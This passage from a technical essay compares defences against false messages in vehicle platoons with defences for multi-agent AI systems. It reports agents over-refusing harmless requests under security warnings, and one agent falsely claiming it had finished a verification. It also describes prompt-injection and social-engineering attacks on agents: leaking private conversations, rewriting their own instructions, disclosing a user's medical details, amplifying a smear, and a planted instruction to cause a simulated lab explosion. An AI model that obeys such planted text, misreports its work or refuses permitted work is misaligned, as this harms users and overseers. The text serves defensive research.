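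Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then sent back the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the dates and number of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs showed that it had not.

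The victims that sought confirmation asked auditors the attacker had named, so every answer came from the attacker. Asking other auditors the attacker had named would only have produced more agreement. A useful check would have gone through a channel the attacker had not supplied, such as the platform operator's list of auditors or the victim's own human user.

Some agents refused to treat agreement as proof. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not give the share of agents that complied or refused, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often. Microsoft Research recommends checking whether sources are independent and training models not to believe a claim just because several agents repeat it.

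### Tying agents to an accountable owner

An authority for AI agents would first have to decide what counts as one member. Car makers can give each vehicle a permanent identity, and an attacker can add another real car only by getting hold of one. Agents have no such limit, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, because anyone with access to a model's files or an agent's key can make unlimited copies that are cryptographically identical. Companies also have legitimate reasons to run thousands of copies of one agent.

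Many proposals therefore tie agents to a person or company that answers for them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Someone verifies the identity of the person or company, then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. The paper recommends this partly to prevent Sybil attacks, and gives the example of a man who uploaded computer-generated music to Spotify and created many fake accounts to stream it, defrauding the company of millions of dollars.

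They also propose giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could carry certificates about, for example, the tools the copy can use. The ID could also link any sub-agents to the copy that created them. With identity binding on Microsoft's platform, a victim could have learned that all three auditors had the same owner.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* builds on an earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which suggests learning from website certificates. Before issuing one, an authority verifies who owns the site. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) also checks the software. It combines a biometric check of the operator, identity records on a blockchain, and a cryptographic proof of which program actually ran. Its developers have built a prototype.

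The operator can also charge for each identity. Douceur's argument about puzzles applies to money too, since an attacker can buy as many identities as it can afford. A fee high enough to stop a well-funded attacker may also keep out an honest hobbyist. If the operator asks for a deposit instead, it has to hold the money for as long as the identity is active. Otherwise the attacker could use the refunded deposit to register the next identity, just as it could reuse its computer for the next puzzle.

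An agent can also publish a signed description of itself, such as the "Agent Card" in A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents communicate. The card lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements, and the publisher can sign it so that others can detect changes. But Otsuka and colleagues note that the publisher writes the description and no third party confirms it. A signed card therefore helps an agent recognise a publisher it already trusts, but doesn't stop one publisher from creating a hundred cards under different names.

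### What companies and governments use now

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared keys, so no one can tell from a log which agent used a key.

SPIFFE is a relatively mature standard for identifying running programs. A system using it checks properties of a program, such as the machine account it runs under and its exact software package, before issuing it a short-lived certificate. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production as part of a larger identity system. Operators can use these certificates to tell thousands of copies of an agent apart, which helps with tracing faults. But the certificates don't show whether two agents from different organisations have the same owner, so they offer little protection against a Sybil attack from outside.

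In *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, Jadhav (2026) describes a commercial platform that combines software controls on an agent's identity and access with optional monitoring in hardware.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). NIST asked for comments on how to identify agents, control their permissions and record their actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session notice that also mentions a planned demonstration project.

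NIST followed the paper with a series of articles. In August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and in late October, Booth (2026) discussed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, as the official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

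### Privacy and open access

The main objection to identity binding is that it would weaken online anonymity. Chan and colleagues accept that this could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. An attacker who obtained the activity records behind an agent's ID could also learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites they visit.

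Chan and colleagues reply that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Or an agent could show that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. They add that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. Their reply is convincing only if the intermediary is secure and the rules for releasing names are strict, and they leave open who should be able to request a name.

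Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce the need to trust an intermediary by letting an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing anything else. Otsuka and colleagues note that such proofs can also prevent websites from linking an agent's visits. But if nobody can link two uses of a credential, its owner can pose as two agents, and the problem with vehicle certificates returns. A platform that wants both privacy and protection from Sybil attacks needs a credential that it can recognise every time an agent uses it there, but that other services can't match to theirs.

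Another objection is that identity checks could close parts of the internet to newcomers. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents. Large companies could easily get their agents recognised, while individuals and small projects might be shut out. Chan and colleagues want it to be possible to link agents to their owners, but not necessarily mandatory. A website could, for instance, let any agent read its pages and ask for an accountable owner only before a purchase or a vote. Small developers would still need an affordable way to get a credential for actions like these.

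The organisations that issue credentials can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### A verified agent can still be hijacked

Identity checks, like signatures, can't keep a genuine member honest. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent can pass every check and act outside its instructions a moment later.

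Some proposals try to tie an agent's identity to its software as well as its owner. Otsuka and colleagues describe one in which the identity includes a fingerprint of the model and its software version, so changing either makes the identity invalid. This would expose an attacker who replaced the model, but not one who planted an instruction in a document the agent reads, because such a prompt injection changes neither the model nor the software.

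An attacker can also gain several voices without fake identities by hijacking real agents. If the attacker takes over three agents that belong to three different companies, each has a valid credential and a real, separate owner. An identity system would correctly count them as three members, although one party controls what they say. Strong identity checks therefore force the attacker to compromise a real agent for each extra voice instead of just registering a new one, but this takes little effort if the same planted text works on all three.

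## Limiting what any one message can make a receiver do

An attacker who hijacks a genuine member passes every identity check, and a careful lie can pass content checks too. A receiver can still protect itself by deciding in advance how much any one message may change its behavior, which limits the damage from undetected false messages.

### A cap on the radio's influence

Lyons and colleagues designed a platoon controller on this principle. Each car adds two terms to get its acceleration. The sensor term is the rule given earlier, with the settings *k*, *c* and *h*, and it can prevent a crash without any help from the radio. The radio term depends on the acceleration that the car ahead broadcasts, and in the simplest version it equals that acceleration. It lets the car hold its distance more precisely, but only within two limits:

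- If gap ≤ (*c* / *k*) × closing speed, the radio term is zero.
- Otherwise, the radio term is at most *k* × (*α* × target gap + *h* × (own speed − platoon speed)).

Closing speed is how much faster the car is going than the one ahead, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

Lyons and colleagues set the ratio *c*/*k* to the time a car needs to stop from top speed under full braking, which is about 3.5 seconds in their simulations. At a gap of 6 metres, a car therefore ignores the radio once it is closing at 1.7 m/s or more. They also chose the settings so that the sensor term alone produces full braking at that point.

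The car can then stop in time even in the worst case. Suppose it is travelling at 90 km/h, 6 metres behind another car and closing at 1.7 m/s, when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the gap shrinks by 1.7 metres a second for the three seconds the car ahead takes to stop, or about 5 metres in total. The follower travels another 0.2 metres before it stops, about 0.8 metres behind the car ahead.

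The cap makes such emergencies rarer. With *α* at 0.5 and a target gap of 6 metres, false data alone can't bring a car closer than 3 metres. To set off the emergency rule, an attacker would have to make one car speed up while the car ahead of it brakes. The cap does not restrict false reports of braking. Those widen the gap ahead of the car that receives them, and the car behind can respond to the real braking with its own sensors.

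### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if each car's sensors are accurate, all the cars have the same maximum braking rate, and the designers know that rate. Lyons and colleagues trust the sensors because an attacker would need a device close to the car to tamper with its lidar (laser distance sensor). Their proof also assumes that brakes respond instantly, though they acknowledge that real brakes do not.

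The braking limit matters a great deal at short range. Suppose two cars 6 metres apart at 90 km/h brake fully at the same moment. If the car ahead slows at 7.8 m/s² and the follower, perhaps heavily loaded, manages only 6.5, the follower needs about 8 metres more to stop, so they collide even though neither sent a false message. Lyons and colleagues say the method does not strictly need identical cars, but their proof covers only identical cars.

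### Falling back on sensors

The cap prevents a crash, but an attacker can still waste fuel and make the gaps between cars swing. Each car also runs a detector, which predicts the car's closing speed from its own acceleration and the acceleration that the car ahead reports, then compares the prediction with the measured closing speed. If they differ by more than a set amount, the car switches from CACC to ACC by setting the radio term to zero. Jamming has the same effect, because it also leaves the car with only its sensor term.

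This detector does not need to be fast. Lyons and colleagues criticise an earlier switching design that is safe only if its detector reacts quickly. An unrestrained car that obeyed a false report of full acceleration would close a 6-metre gap in about 1.6 seconds, but the detector Ghosh and Roy tested took up to 8 seconds to respond.

The fallback also has to be string stable, which the commercial ACC systems that Gunter and colleagues tested were not. Lyons and colleagues made the sensor term string stable before adding the radio. In a test with four small robots, the spacing varied about 50% more in ACC mode than in CACC mode, but the platoon stayed stable.

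### Moving the suspect car to the back

If only one car is sending false data, the platoon can isolate it and let the others go back to using the radio. Every car keeps a list of the order in which the cars drive. When car 3 in a platoon of five stops trusting car 2, the cars look for a new order that changes as few neighbours as possible without putting car 3 behind car 2 again. The new order is 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, which puts car 2 last, so no car depends on its messages.

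An attacker can lie about the list too. If a car in a platoon of more than three names the wrong neighbours, at least two others contradict it, and the platoon trusts the majority. A car could also falsely accuse the one ahead. Lyons and colleagues consider this a minor threat, because the accuser becomes the leader and then has no car ahead to accuse. In some of the platoons that Kalogiannis and colleagues simulated, leading gives an attacker more opportunities, but in this scheme the next car's cap still applies.

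Unlike the cap, reordering depends on the assumption that the suspect car drives normally and that its only fault is sending bad messages. An attacker who also controls how the car moves could refuse to give way while the others overtake.

### Results in simulation and on four robots

For the main simulations, Lyons and colleagues switched the detector off. They had 11 cars drive 6 metres apart at 90 km/h and falsified the radio data that every car received, using constant, oscillating or random values. They did 1,000 runs of 100 seconds for each kind of attack, and at the end of each run the lead car braked as hard as it could.

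| Controller | Safe during the attack | Safe when the leader then braked |
|---|---|---|
| Capped radio term | 100% | 100% |
| Predictive controller, short planning horizon | 100% | 28–54% |
| Predictive controller, long planning horizon | 91–100% | 0–8% |
| A 2018 design that also limits the radio's contribution | 100% | 0% |

The 2018 design failed because it limits the radio term without accounting for both terms acting through the same brakes. During an emergency stop, the sensor term alone can use all the braking force, and the design's calculation no longer holds. Its developers did not design it for emergency stops, so the comparison is somewhat harsh, but the failure shows that a cap protects a car only if the rest of the controller is safe at its physical limits.

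While the attacks lasted, no car under the capped controller came closer than 4 metres to the one ahead. A simple calculation gives the same figure. A constant false acceleration pulls a car forward until the sensor term cancels it, at which point the gap is too short by the false acceleration divided by *k*. The cars could accelerate at up to 4.9 m/s² and *k* was 2.46, so the largest plausible false acceleration shortens the gap by 2 metres.

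In the robot test, four small robots drove at about 1 m/s with a target gap of half a metre. The leader's messages alternated every five seconds between full acceleration and full braking. With the detector off, the follower's gap fluctuated, but the robots did not collide. With the detector on, the follower stopped using the radio within a few seconds, and the other robots then overtook the leader.

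The robots could not measure relative speed, however, so each one received the speed of the robot ahead by radio. The attack did not falsify those speeds, but doing so would have corrupted the sensor term the guarantee depends on. The test therefore supports the cap but does not show what happens when the trusted measurements are wrong.

### Correcting false data instead of capping it

In *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, Eslami and Yu (2026) have each car estimate what an attacker added to a message and subtract it. "Switched" means that the way a car's powertrain responds can change, for example when the car shifts gear.

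Each car broadcasts a second signal alongside its position, speed and acceleration. It calculates this signal from its own movement, using a formula that alternates between two versions on a schedule the receiver also knows. The receiver applies the same formula to the movement data it received. If someone has altered the message, the result doesn't match the second signal, and the receiver can work out how much the attacker added from how the mismatch changes when the formula switches.

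One simulation had a lead vehicle and seven followers travelling at 72 km/h, with normal gaps of 29 metres and an attack on every radio link. When the false position swung slowly back and forth, the smallest gap was 25.9 metres with the correction and 3.6 metres without it. When the false position grew without limit, the smallest gap was 25.9 metres with the correction and 13.3 metres without it. In a similar test, a method that discards the most extreme of several neighbours' reports let the gap fall to 9.4 metres, because no honest report was left to use.

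The remaining error depends on how fast the false data changes, not on how large the false values are. The method can easily subtract false data that changes slowly, but a sudden change can mislead the car for a time. Eslami and Yu leave braking limits and collision guarantees to future work, so their method improves a platoon's performance under attack but doesn't guarantee that the cars won't crash.

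It also works better against attacks on messages in transit than against attacks by an insider. A car whose own software is compromised could apply the formula to its false position, so the two signals would agree. The cap used by Lyons and colleagues does not depend on the sender calculating anything honestly.

### Treating another agent's message as data

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the radio term is anything that another agent writes. Jing and colleagues say that such a message should remain "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal". They propose a contract for every connection in a system, which sets limits on trust, authority, capability and state. In the bug-report team, the contract for the agent that writes summaries might be:

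- **Trust:** other agents treat its text as unverified.
- **Authority:** it can't give orders.
- **Capability:** it can read reports but use no other tools.
- **State:** it can't write to files that other agents load when they start.

A message breaks the contract only if its effect exceeds one of these limits. Jing and colleagues find that researchers have studied isolation between agents less systematically than attacks by users or through outside content.

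Telling a model to treat messages as data is not enough, because the model may still obey them. CaMeL is a design that enforces the separation with ordinary software. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as separating planning from data processing, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, and no outside text, and writes a plan that lists which tools to use and in what order.
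2. Another model, which can't use tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values that the plan needs.
3. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, stores those values in named variables. The planning model can refer to a variable without seeing its contents.
4. The interpreter carries out the plan. It tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool.

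Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's bug reports and wants it sent to the lead developer. If one of the reports contains a planted instruction to install software, it can distort the summary, but it can't add an installation step, because the plan was complete before any model read the reports.

### Permissions that shrink after contact with untrusted text

A plan still needs rules about the values used in its steps. If one step is to email whoever filed the report, the attacker gets to choose the address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a related system that labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that anything derived even partly from untrusted data is labeled untrusted, and anything derived even partly from secret data is labeled secret.

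The system then applies two kinds of rule. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to take it. The second allows an agent to send data only to recipients who may read it. In a permissive version, the agent may also send data to other recipients if the decision came entirely from trusted sources, since the user may have asked for it. A restrictive version always requires both a permitted recipient and a decision that came entirely from trusted sources.

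Like the platoon's cap, these rules depend on the situation. A car loses its radio term when the gap becomes too short for its closing speed, and an agent loses its riskier permissions once it has read something an attacker could have written.

The strict rule also blocks legitimate work, because it refuses every consequential action once untrusted text is present. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared it with a rule based on provenance, meaning where each value in a request came from. The test used a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions. The provenance rule allowed some consequential actions after untrusted text appeared, if the values involved met its conditions. For example, it could allow a payment to an account number that the user supplied, even if the agent had also read a suspicious email.

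A program enforces these limits, so they work even when the model has been fooled, like the gate that Zhu and colleagues tested. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a gateway that checks every tool call against two fixed rules. The test assumes that the agent has obeyed the attacker completely, and replays the attacker's intended calls for 949 combinations of task and attack. Lyons and colleagues did much the same when they switched off their detector. The replay test counts an attack as blocked if the gateway refuses any one of the attack's expected calls, but an attacker might reach the same goal by other steps.

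*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general case for this approach, arguing that designers should assume individual models will fail and should make the whole system secure anyway. To do this, it recommends separating instructions from data, granting each agent as few permissions as possible and controlling where information flows. According to the paper, these measures should stop a large share of attacks, but only after researchers solve several open problems.

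### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap between them. In the bug-report team, the first agent might handle the report safely as data and then send a summary of it to the second agent. If the second agent's planning model accepts that message as a request, the text planted in the report becomes an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this failure boundary laundering.

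Multi-CaMeL gives every message between agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for values that came from tools. The interpreter keeps anything derived from untrusted data out of the instruction channel. It also passes on the record of where each value came from, so an agent three handoffs away can still apply the right rule to a sentence that began in an outsider's bug report.

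The main weakness of a fixed plan is that it can't respond to what the agent reads. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan written before the agent sees untrusted information can't use that information unless the system allows replanning or restricted feedback. This is a serious problem for a team that has to read a bug report to know what to fix.

Restricted feedback is the closest equivalent to a capped radio term. The model that reads the report could, for instance, choose one of four severity levels and one of twenty program components. A malicious report could then send the team to the wrong component or make a trivial fault look urgent, but it could not otherwise affect the plan. However, the team would lose any useful detail that didn't fit those choices.

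### Whose authority an action needs

Separating data from commands does not stop an attack that looks like an ordinary question. In one Microsoft Research test, the attacker told an agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, which all went back to the attacker.

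None of those questions was a suspicious command. A rule on who may receive medical data would have stopped the disclosure however the request was worded. Permission to relax such a rule should come from the principal (the person or organisation the receiving agent acts for) through a channel that other agents can't write to. Microsoft Research similarly recommends that models treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and refuse instructions that conflict with what their principal wants.

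Human approval works best for rare actions with clear consequences. A person who has to approve forty requests an hour may stop reading them, and can learn little from a request to "update the configuration". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, Prudentia, that separates permission to trust a piece of data from approval to perform an action. A user could then accept a supplier's invoice as genuine without authorising the agent to pay it.

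### Working alone

A car can stop using the radio because it can drive without it. An agent can do the same only if it has its own access to what it needs. If an agent that compares suppliers stops trusting another agent's price list, it can look up the prices itself, though more slowly. An agent that merges the work of five other agents has nothing to do without them, so it can only stop and ask for help.

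There are also options between stopping and carrying on as normal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions APPA, a system that checks each proposed action and, when a rule blocks one path, lets the agent continue in isolated branches of its work.

An attacker can exploit any fallback by triggering it on purpose. Jamming forces a car to fall back to adaptive cruise control (ACC), and a few messages designed to look malicious could make agents stop cooperating. An attacker may be able to keep a team in its fallback for hours, so developers need one that the team can tolerate for that long.

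### What suspicion costs in cooperation

Developers can also make agents more cautious, which lowers the chance that they obey a bad message but doesn't limit what happens if they do. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this caution. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager, a safety consultant and a technician that controlled a robot. After the agents started work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the manager or the technician, so it usually had to spread to other agents to do harm.

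The researchers tested four defences. Two added a warning to the agents' standing instructions, either to look out for attempts to manipulate them (passive) or to also alert others (active). The other two gave agents false memories of having safely handled a malicious message, either by ignoring it (passive) or by ignoring it and warning a colleague (active).

The memories did not mention explosions. One active memory, shown in the appendix by Peigné and colleagues, described an urgent request to have the robot send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. The agent found the request bizarre and told a colleague about a possible security breach.

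For each of five OpenAI models, the researchers ran the laboratory 36 times with each defence. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents followed. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
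| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active memories cut the share of runs that ended in an explosion from 23% to 10% without measurably reducing cooperation. The warnings gave similar protection, and the differences between them and active memories were within the margin of error. But the warnings also made agents refuse many harmless requests. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both warnings prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests the agents followed fell from 92% to 26% with the passive warning and 17% with the active one.

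The defences also reduced the number of messages from agents that were following the malicious instruction. The largest reduction was 2.8 messages per run, for GPT-4 Turbo with a passive warning. The effects of the defences varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without passive memories, and both warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones. In *Mind Viruses*, a more specific warning completely stopped four harmful instructions from spreading among newer models. Following odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation. Even so, the broader lesson still applies that a test that counts only prevented attacks can make a defence look good when it mainly makes agents refuse to help each other.

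Even with the best defence, one run in ten ended in an explosion. If a hard limit in the robot's control software had blocked certain combinations of substances, no message could have caused the explosion, whichever agents believed it. The limit would have interfered only with experiments that needed those combinations.

### Protective habits that nobody planned

Nobody had told the agents on Microsoft's platform to warn each other. The agent that warned others most persistently had only a general instruction to protect its user's private data. New agents also picked up the norms in the popular statement on privacy before encountering any of the attacks.

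Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much these norms reduced the success of attacks, and few agents started them. An attacker can also use norms that spread by popularity to make agents distrust the wrong member. In the smear campaign on the same platform, the attacker got a trusted agent to post a false warning about another agent's behaviour. The warning drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. When one agent objected to the "witch hunt", others voted its comment down.

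### Which actions have a hard limit

Lyons and colleagues can calculate which accelerations are safe because physics and the car's design determine how hard it can brake, and a collision is precisely defined. For AI agents, an operator has to choose most limits and can enforce them reliably only when a program can check them without interpreting language.

| Action | Possible hard limit | What a bad message could still cause |
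|---|---|---|
| Paying bills | A daily total and a list of approved payees | A wrong payment to an approved payee |
| Sending data | A list of permitted recipients for each type of data | A leak through a permitted recipient |
| Installing software | Approved packages and versions only | Installation of an approved package with an unknown flaw |
| Deleting files | One folder, with backups the agent can't change | Loss of work since the last backup |
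| Using paid services | A maximum number of calls per hour | Wasted calls up to that number |
| Writing summaries, advice or plans | None on the meaning | A persuasive false conclusion |

Limits like these need to cover totals as well as single actions. A cap of $500 per payment still allows a $50,000 loss if an attacker can trigger a hundred payments. With a cap of $500 per agent per day, ten agents that all obey a false message for three days can lose at most $15,000, whether the sender was faulty, hijacked or misaligned. This limit holds only if a program outside the agents tracks their spending, just as the platoon's cap depends on a gap measurement that the sender can't alter.

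The last row of the table covers much of what language models do. A false summary can lead a company to cancel the wrong project, and operators can't catch the error by checking a number against a limit. They can often limit the next step instead. For example, a team can't set a numerical limit on how harmful a piece of code can be, but it can confine new code to an isolated test machine until someone with the right authority releases it. Operators can't contain advice to a person this way, because the harm begins when the person believes it.

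## Combining answers when some agents are wrong or lying

When no hard limit can catch a false conclusion, a team can ask several agents the same question and combine their answers. How well this works depends on how many agents are faulty or compromised, whether those agents can tell different colleagues different things, and whether the honest agents make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are the main problem when the agents are language models.

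### Why three members can't cope with one liar

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a member may behave arbitrarily, including telling different members different things. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who imagined generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. When one member sends an order to the others, a solution has to meet two conditions:

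- All honest receivers follow the same order.
- If the sender is honest, they follow the order it sent.

Three members can't guarantee both if one of them may lie. Suppose a coordinator tells two workers, A and B, whether to release a piece of software, and the workers then compare notes. Worker A might face either of these situations:

- The coordinator is honest and sends "release" to both. B lies and tells A that its order was "hold".
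- The coordinator lies, sending "release" to A and "hold" to B. B truthfully tells A that its order was "hold".

A receives the same messages whether the coordinator is honest or lying. A has to release the software when the coordinator is honest, so it must also do so when the coordinator lies. By the same reasoning, B must always follow the order it received directly, so when the coordinator lies, B holds and the two honest workers do opposite things.

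Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Each of the three workers passes the coordinator's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders it has received. If one worker lies, each honest worker still has two true copies of the order. If the coordinator lies, all three workers end up with the same set of orders and so make the same decision, defaulting to "hold" if there is no majority.

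In general, agreement despite *f* liars needs at least 3*f* + 1 members if messages are unsigned, so seven members can tolerate two liars and ten can tolerate three. The method also requires members to report what others reported to them, so a single order takes 156 messages with seven members and two possible liars.

Signatures remove this threshold. If the workers forward the coordinator's signed orders to each other, they can catch a coordinator that sends conflicting orders, because both workers see its signature on each one. A lying worker can't invent an order because it can't forge the coordinator's signature. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages allow agreement with any number of liars, as long as messages between honest members arrive and members can detect when one is missing. A shared log that every agent can read but none can edit would help similarly, since a liar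 would have to tell everyone the same thing.

However, if the original input is wrong, the method ensures only that all honest members use the same wrong input. Finding the right answer by majority vote requires several sources, most of them correct. Lamport and colleagues also point out that voting assumes "all the nonfaulty processors will produce the same output", but two nonfaulty language models often produce different outputs.

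### Dropping the most extreme numbers

Honest members can give slightly different answers if the answers are numbers. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse a rule for networks whose members repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. Each member assumes that at most *f* of its neighbours are bad. In every round, it does the following:

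1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the *f* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *f*.
3. Of the values below its own, it drops the *f* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *f*.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a member has the value 22, its neighbours report 20, 21, 23 and 90, and *f* is 1. The plain average of all five numbers is 35.2. Under the trimming rule, the member drops the highest value, 90, and the lowest, 20, then averages 21, 22 and 23 to get 22. It discards an honest value along with the false one, but it doesn't need to know which neighbour lied.

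Without trimming, one member that never changes its value can pull the whole network towards that value. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members in which the best-connected one turned malicious. It drove the others outside the range of their starting values when they used plain averaging, but they agreed on a value within that range when they used the trimming rule.

A liar can still choose where in the range of honest values the group ends up, by picking a value and sticking to it. Trimming therefore protects well when honest values are close together, as when several cars measure the speed of the same truck, but poorly when they are far apart. If honest agents forecast sales of anywhere between $1 million and $10 million, a liar can steer the group to either end.

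The rule also needs a suitable network. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. If each honest member has at most *f* bad neighbours, a (2*f* + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement. Even if *f* of the 2*f* + 1 outside neighbours lie and the rule drops *f* honest ones, one honest value from outside remains. Five members that all listen to each other meet this condition for *f* = 1.

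Having many links doesn't guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two groups of four in which each member listens to everyone in its own group and two members of the other. Suppose one group starts at 10, the other at 20, and *f* is 2. Every member drops both outside values as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though nobody is lying. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build networks with the highest possible robustness and the fewest links needed to reach it.

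### When one car lies about what it sees

Cars can share what their sensors detect, so that one car learns about a pedestrian hidden from it by a parked lorry. Many systems send partly processed data from each car's neural network, because this takes less radio capacity than raw sensor data. The receiving car combines these data with its own. An attacker can alter the shared data in ways that are hard to spot but cause the receiver to miss real vehicles or detect ones that don't exist.

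*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes ROBOSAC, a defence for cars that share sensor data. The receiving car first detects nearby objects using only its own sensors, then repeats the detection with data from a few randomly chosen cars added. If the two results are similar enough, it accepts the combined result. Otherwise it tries another random group, and if it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own sensors.

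The chance that at least one of these groups contains no attacker is

chance = 1 − [1 − (1 − *η*)^*s*]^*N*

where *η* is the share of attackers, *s* is the number of cars in each group and *N* is the number of attempts. With 20% attackers, groups of three and seven attempts, the chance is 99.3%. The formula is slightly optimistic for small teams. If exactly one of five cars is an attacker, a random group of three avoids it 40% of the time, so the chance over seven attempts is 97%.

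Li and colleagues tested this case on simulated data from six cars at a junction. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. One car scored 63.5 with only its own sensors and 81.3 when the other five shared honest data. When one of the five was an attacker and there was no defence, the score fell to 39.7, much lower than with the car's own sensors alone. The ROBOSAC defence raised it to 77.3.

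This defence uses the car's own view as the reference, although the car asks for help because that view is incomplete. The defence therefore has to accept some differences, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle attack might be small enough to be accepted too. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) objects that the method needs to know the share of attackers in advance. Li and colleagues do provide a way to estimate this share, by trusting everyone at first and then trying smaller groups, but they assume that it stays fixed.

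Several other defences have followed. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes one that learns how well pairs of cars' observations match and gives suspicious cars less weight. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such methods cope with several attackers in simulated scenes with two to seven cars. It used a subtler attack, designed to make false data resemble honest data. LUCIA, one of the defences tested, trusts cars whose data resemble the others'. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, it was 0.91.

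| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but barely helped against two. The attackers had not coordinated, but their false data were similar enough to look like agreement. He and colleagues' method, GLST, also compares each car's data with the receiver's own view, especially in areas where the receiver's own perception is uncertain. It then gives suspicious cars less weight instead of excluding them. ROBOSAC oddly scored higher against two attackers than against one, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

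In a scene with at most six other cars, four attackers outnumber the honest helpers, so a majority vote would fail. It would also fail among fake members. The receiver's own sensors make a defence possible. As with the platoon controller that took in data from every vehicle, data from more members help only if the receiver has a sound way to combine them.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

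One result with language-model agents seems to break the classical bound, which allows only two liars among seven agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of seven gave correct answers even when six were malicious.

However, the malicious agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside one GPT-4o mini, and weren't told to lie. Each task had ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In a fully connected team solving school maths problems, 63% of the agents' first answers were correct. If six of the seven agents had always been wrong, at most 14% could have been correct.

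The researchers then added a method called CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents. One version asks each agent how confident it is. The other estimates confidence from a model's internal activations, using a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. In fully connected teams, the second version raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14% to 100%. The first version did much worse on safety questions, and in one topology the share fell from 20% to 9%.

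These results show that a team can sometimes find its one competent member. They are consistent with the bound, which limits what a system can guarantee when some members may do anything, including lie about their confidence. An attacker could also refuse to share its model's activations, or fake them.

### Letting the receiver judge

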